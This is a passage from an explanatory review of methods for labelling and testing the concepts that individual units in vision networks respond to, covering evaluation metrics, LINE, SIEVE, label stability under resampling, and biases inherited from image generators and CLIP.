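| Correlation, half of the sample from the top activations | 87.8 | 60.3 |

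Only five scores passed both tests, including in simulations with perfectly labelled units: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines the two shares) and AUPRC (which summarises the two shares over all thresholds).

Metrics fail mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in one image in 1,000 and the unit detects it perfectly. Removing half of the concept's labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels still correctly predict an inactive unit for almost every image. Oikarinen and colleagues counted only falls of more than 0.001, so accuracy fails the test. IoU ignores images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, so it falls from 1 to 0.5.

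Correlation passed with ordinary random sampling but failed when half of the sample came from the unit's strongest activations. Such a sample contains too few images that would show a label is too general.

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests using only generated images favour labels that are too specific, and that nobody should rely on these tests alone. An image generated for "cat" also shows fur, but its only recorded label is "cat", so the tester can't use it as an example of fur that the label "dog" doesn't cover. Their conclusion also applies to the original evaluation of MAIA, which they list as using a variant of MAD on generated images.

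A second comparison measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known concepts, mostly output units. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation did best at 0.88, while the share of activating images that fit the label, the usual human check, reached 0.67. Cosine similarity passed the two tests but depends heavily on a unit's average activation, so passing them doesn't make a score reliable in every respect.

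### LINE on two kinds of test

Zaigrajew and colleagues report both CoSy scores and correlations for LINE, using 100 units from each of six networks. LINE had the highest average AUC, at 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for DnD, which captions cropped images and summarises the captions with a language model. The size of the lead is uncertain because Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.97 for LINE and 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, whereas Kopf and colleagues found 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect on the same layer with different units and settings.

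The second test used SigLIP, an image-text model like CLIP, to score how well each photograph matched a unit's label, then correlated these scores with the unit's activations. It used no generated images and covered the whole range of activations. LINE again had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, which accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. DnD had 0.041, and the other two methods had 0.024.

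The correlation is too small to support Zaigrajew and colleagues' interpretation that LINE's labels fit the full range of activations, even if errors in SigLIP's scores partly explain why it is so low. LINE's first place also depends on the two transformers, where a bug in DnD's original code affected DnD's results. On the four convolutional networks, LINE averaged 0.056 and DnD 0.058.

### Select, hypothesize and verify

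*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIEVE, a labelling method that includes a test of each label. SIEVE first selects units that activate much more strongly for some images than for others. It divides each unit's 99th-percentile activation across the probe images by its median activation, and drops the unit if the ratio is below a threshold, usually 10. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 photographs that activate it most, crops them to their most active regions and groups similar crops, so a polysemantic unit can get a separate label for each group. CLIP then picks the two best-matching phrases for each group from a fixed list.

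To verify a phrase, SIEVE generates images of it and measures the *activation rate*, the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the probe images do. Two phrases came from the photographs that most activated one ResNet-18 unit. The rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards".

Labels from earlier methods often failed this test. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate, meaning the share of images generated from a label that strongly activated its unit, ranged from 45 per cent for Network Dissection to 58 per cent for the better version of CLIP-Dissect. A random probe image would do so only 1 per cent of the time. These averages don't show how many labels were wrong, because an average of 50 per cent could arise if half of the labels always worked or if every label worked half the time.

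SIEVE's rate was 86 per cent, but this is an average taken after discarding labels with below-average rates. If three labels have rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, and dropping the third label raises it to 0.8. The same filter would raise CLIP-Dissect's rate too. Without this verification step, SIEVE's rate was 73 per cent, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58 per cent, although SIEVE still has the advantage of leaving out units with no clear preference.

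The activation rate is also evidence on only the first of the two questions. If the fur unit responded strongly to every generated image of a dog, the label "dog" would have a rate of 100 per cent for that unit.

### How stable a label is

Changing the probe dataset can change a unit's label. When researchers ran CLIP-Dissect on one ResNet-50 unit with probe datasets of 100 to 50,000 images, the labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in December 2025, provides two guarantees about this kind of variation.

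The first concerns how far a label's score on the probe dataset can be from its true score over all images of the same kind. It assumes that the list of candidate labels is finite and that the probe images are independent random draws from those images. If accuracy is the score, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error for every label on the list is at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

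where $|C|$ is the number of labels and $n$ the number of images. With 1,000 labels, 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is at most about 0.01. The label with the highest measured score is then within 0.02 of the best label on the list.

For IoU, $n$ counts only images where the unit is active or the concept is present. If these are 1 per cent of the 50,000, the error can reach 0.10, so the chosen label's IoU could be 0.21 below the best label's. Accuracy has the tightest guarantee of the scores analysed this way, but it fails both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

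This guarantee covers only sampling error, so the best label on the list may still be a poor one. If CLIP is used to identify the images that show feathers, the guarantee applies to what CLIP classifies as feathers.

The second guarantee concerns a set of candidate labels. The method draws 100 new probe datasets, each the same size as the original, by picking images from the original at random and allowing repeats, and labels the unit once with each. Suppose 60 runs give "feather", 25 give "bird", 12 give "wing" and 3 give "fern". The method adds labels in order of frequency until they cover at least 95 runs, which gives the set {feather, bird, wing}. A label outside the set can have come from at most five runs, so the right label is unlikely to be left out if each run has a good chance of finding it.

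This argument assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other label's by a fixed margin. The guarantee gets weaker as this margin shrinks, so it helps least when labels such as "dog", "fur" and "brown texture" fit almost equally well. The proof also assumes the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same original images. If every furry animal in the probe dataset is a dog, "dog" and "fur" will have the same score however often the method resamples.

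The experiments compared Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect using this procedure. The table shows the share of runs that produced a unit's most frequent label and the number of labels needed to cover 90 per cent of runs, both averaged over units.

| Network | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect |
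|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Neither method was more stable on every network. On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection's most frequent label appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs, so a single run gave little reason to trust the result. With CLIP-Dissect on the same network, the 100 resamples used to check stability added only about 30 per cent to the running time, because the images had to pass through the networks only once.

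### What the tests inherit from other models

A test that uses generated images depends on how the image generator depicts the label. Given the prompt "dog", the generator will probably produce furry dogs and few hairless ones, so the test can't distinguish the label "dog" from "fur". Given "quill", it may add an ink bottle if the two often appeared together in its training images. A tester can reduce this problem by using more specific prompts, such as "hairless dog" or "quill on bare sand", and checking that the images match them.

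Generators also have trouble with abstract words and unfamiliar kinds of image. LINE failed to produce useful images for "weighted axis". Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, and the generated images differed from real ones in perspective and texture. SIEVE's activation rate was 75 per cent for this network and 84 per cent for one trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's rates were 43 and 57 per cent. The activation rate alone can't show how much of each drop came from wrong labels and how much from poor images.

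A labelling method can also gain an advantage by using the same image generator as the test. LINE and CoSy both use Stable Diffusion XL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlations with SigLIP hardly changed, so the labels had probably not become worse.

Image-text models create a similar dependence. If CLIP gives high "feather" scores to ferns, CLIP-Dissect may label a fern unit "feather", and a test that uses CLIP to find feathers will confirm the label. Using SigLIP for the test helps only where the two models make different mistakes. A person can check for such mistakes by looking at some of the photographs that the model used in the test scored highest for "feather".

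Editing real photographs avoids generating whole scenes but still relies on a generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues used one to remove the object named in a label and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the corresponding units' activations to almost zero. In other cases, the generator left the object in place or added artefacts, so the change in activation couldn't show whether the label was right.
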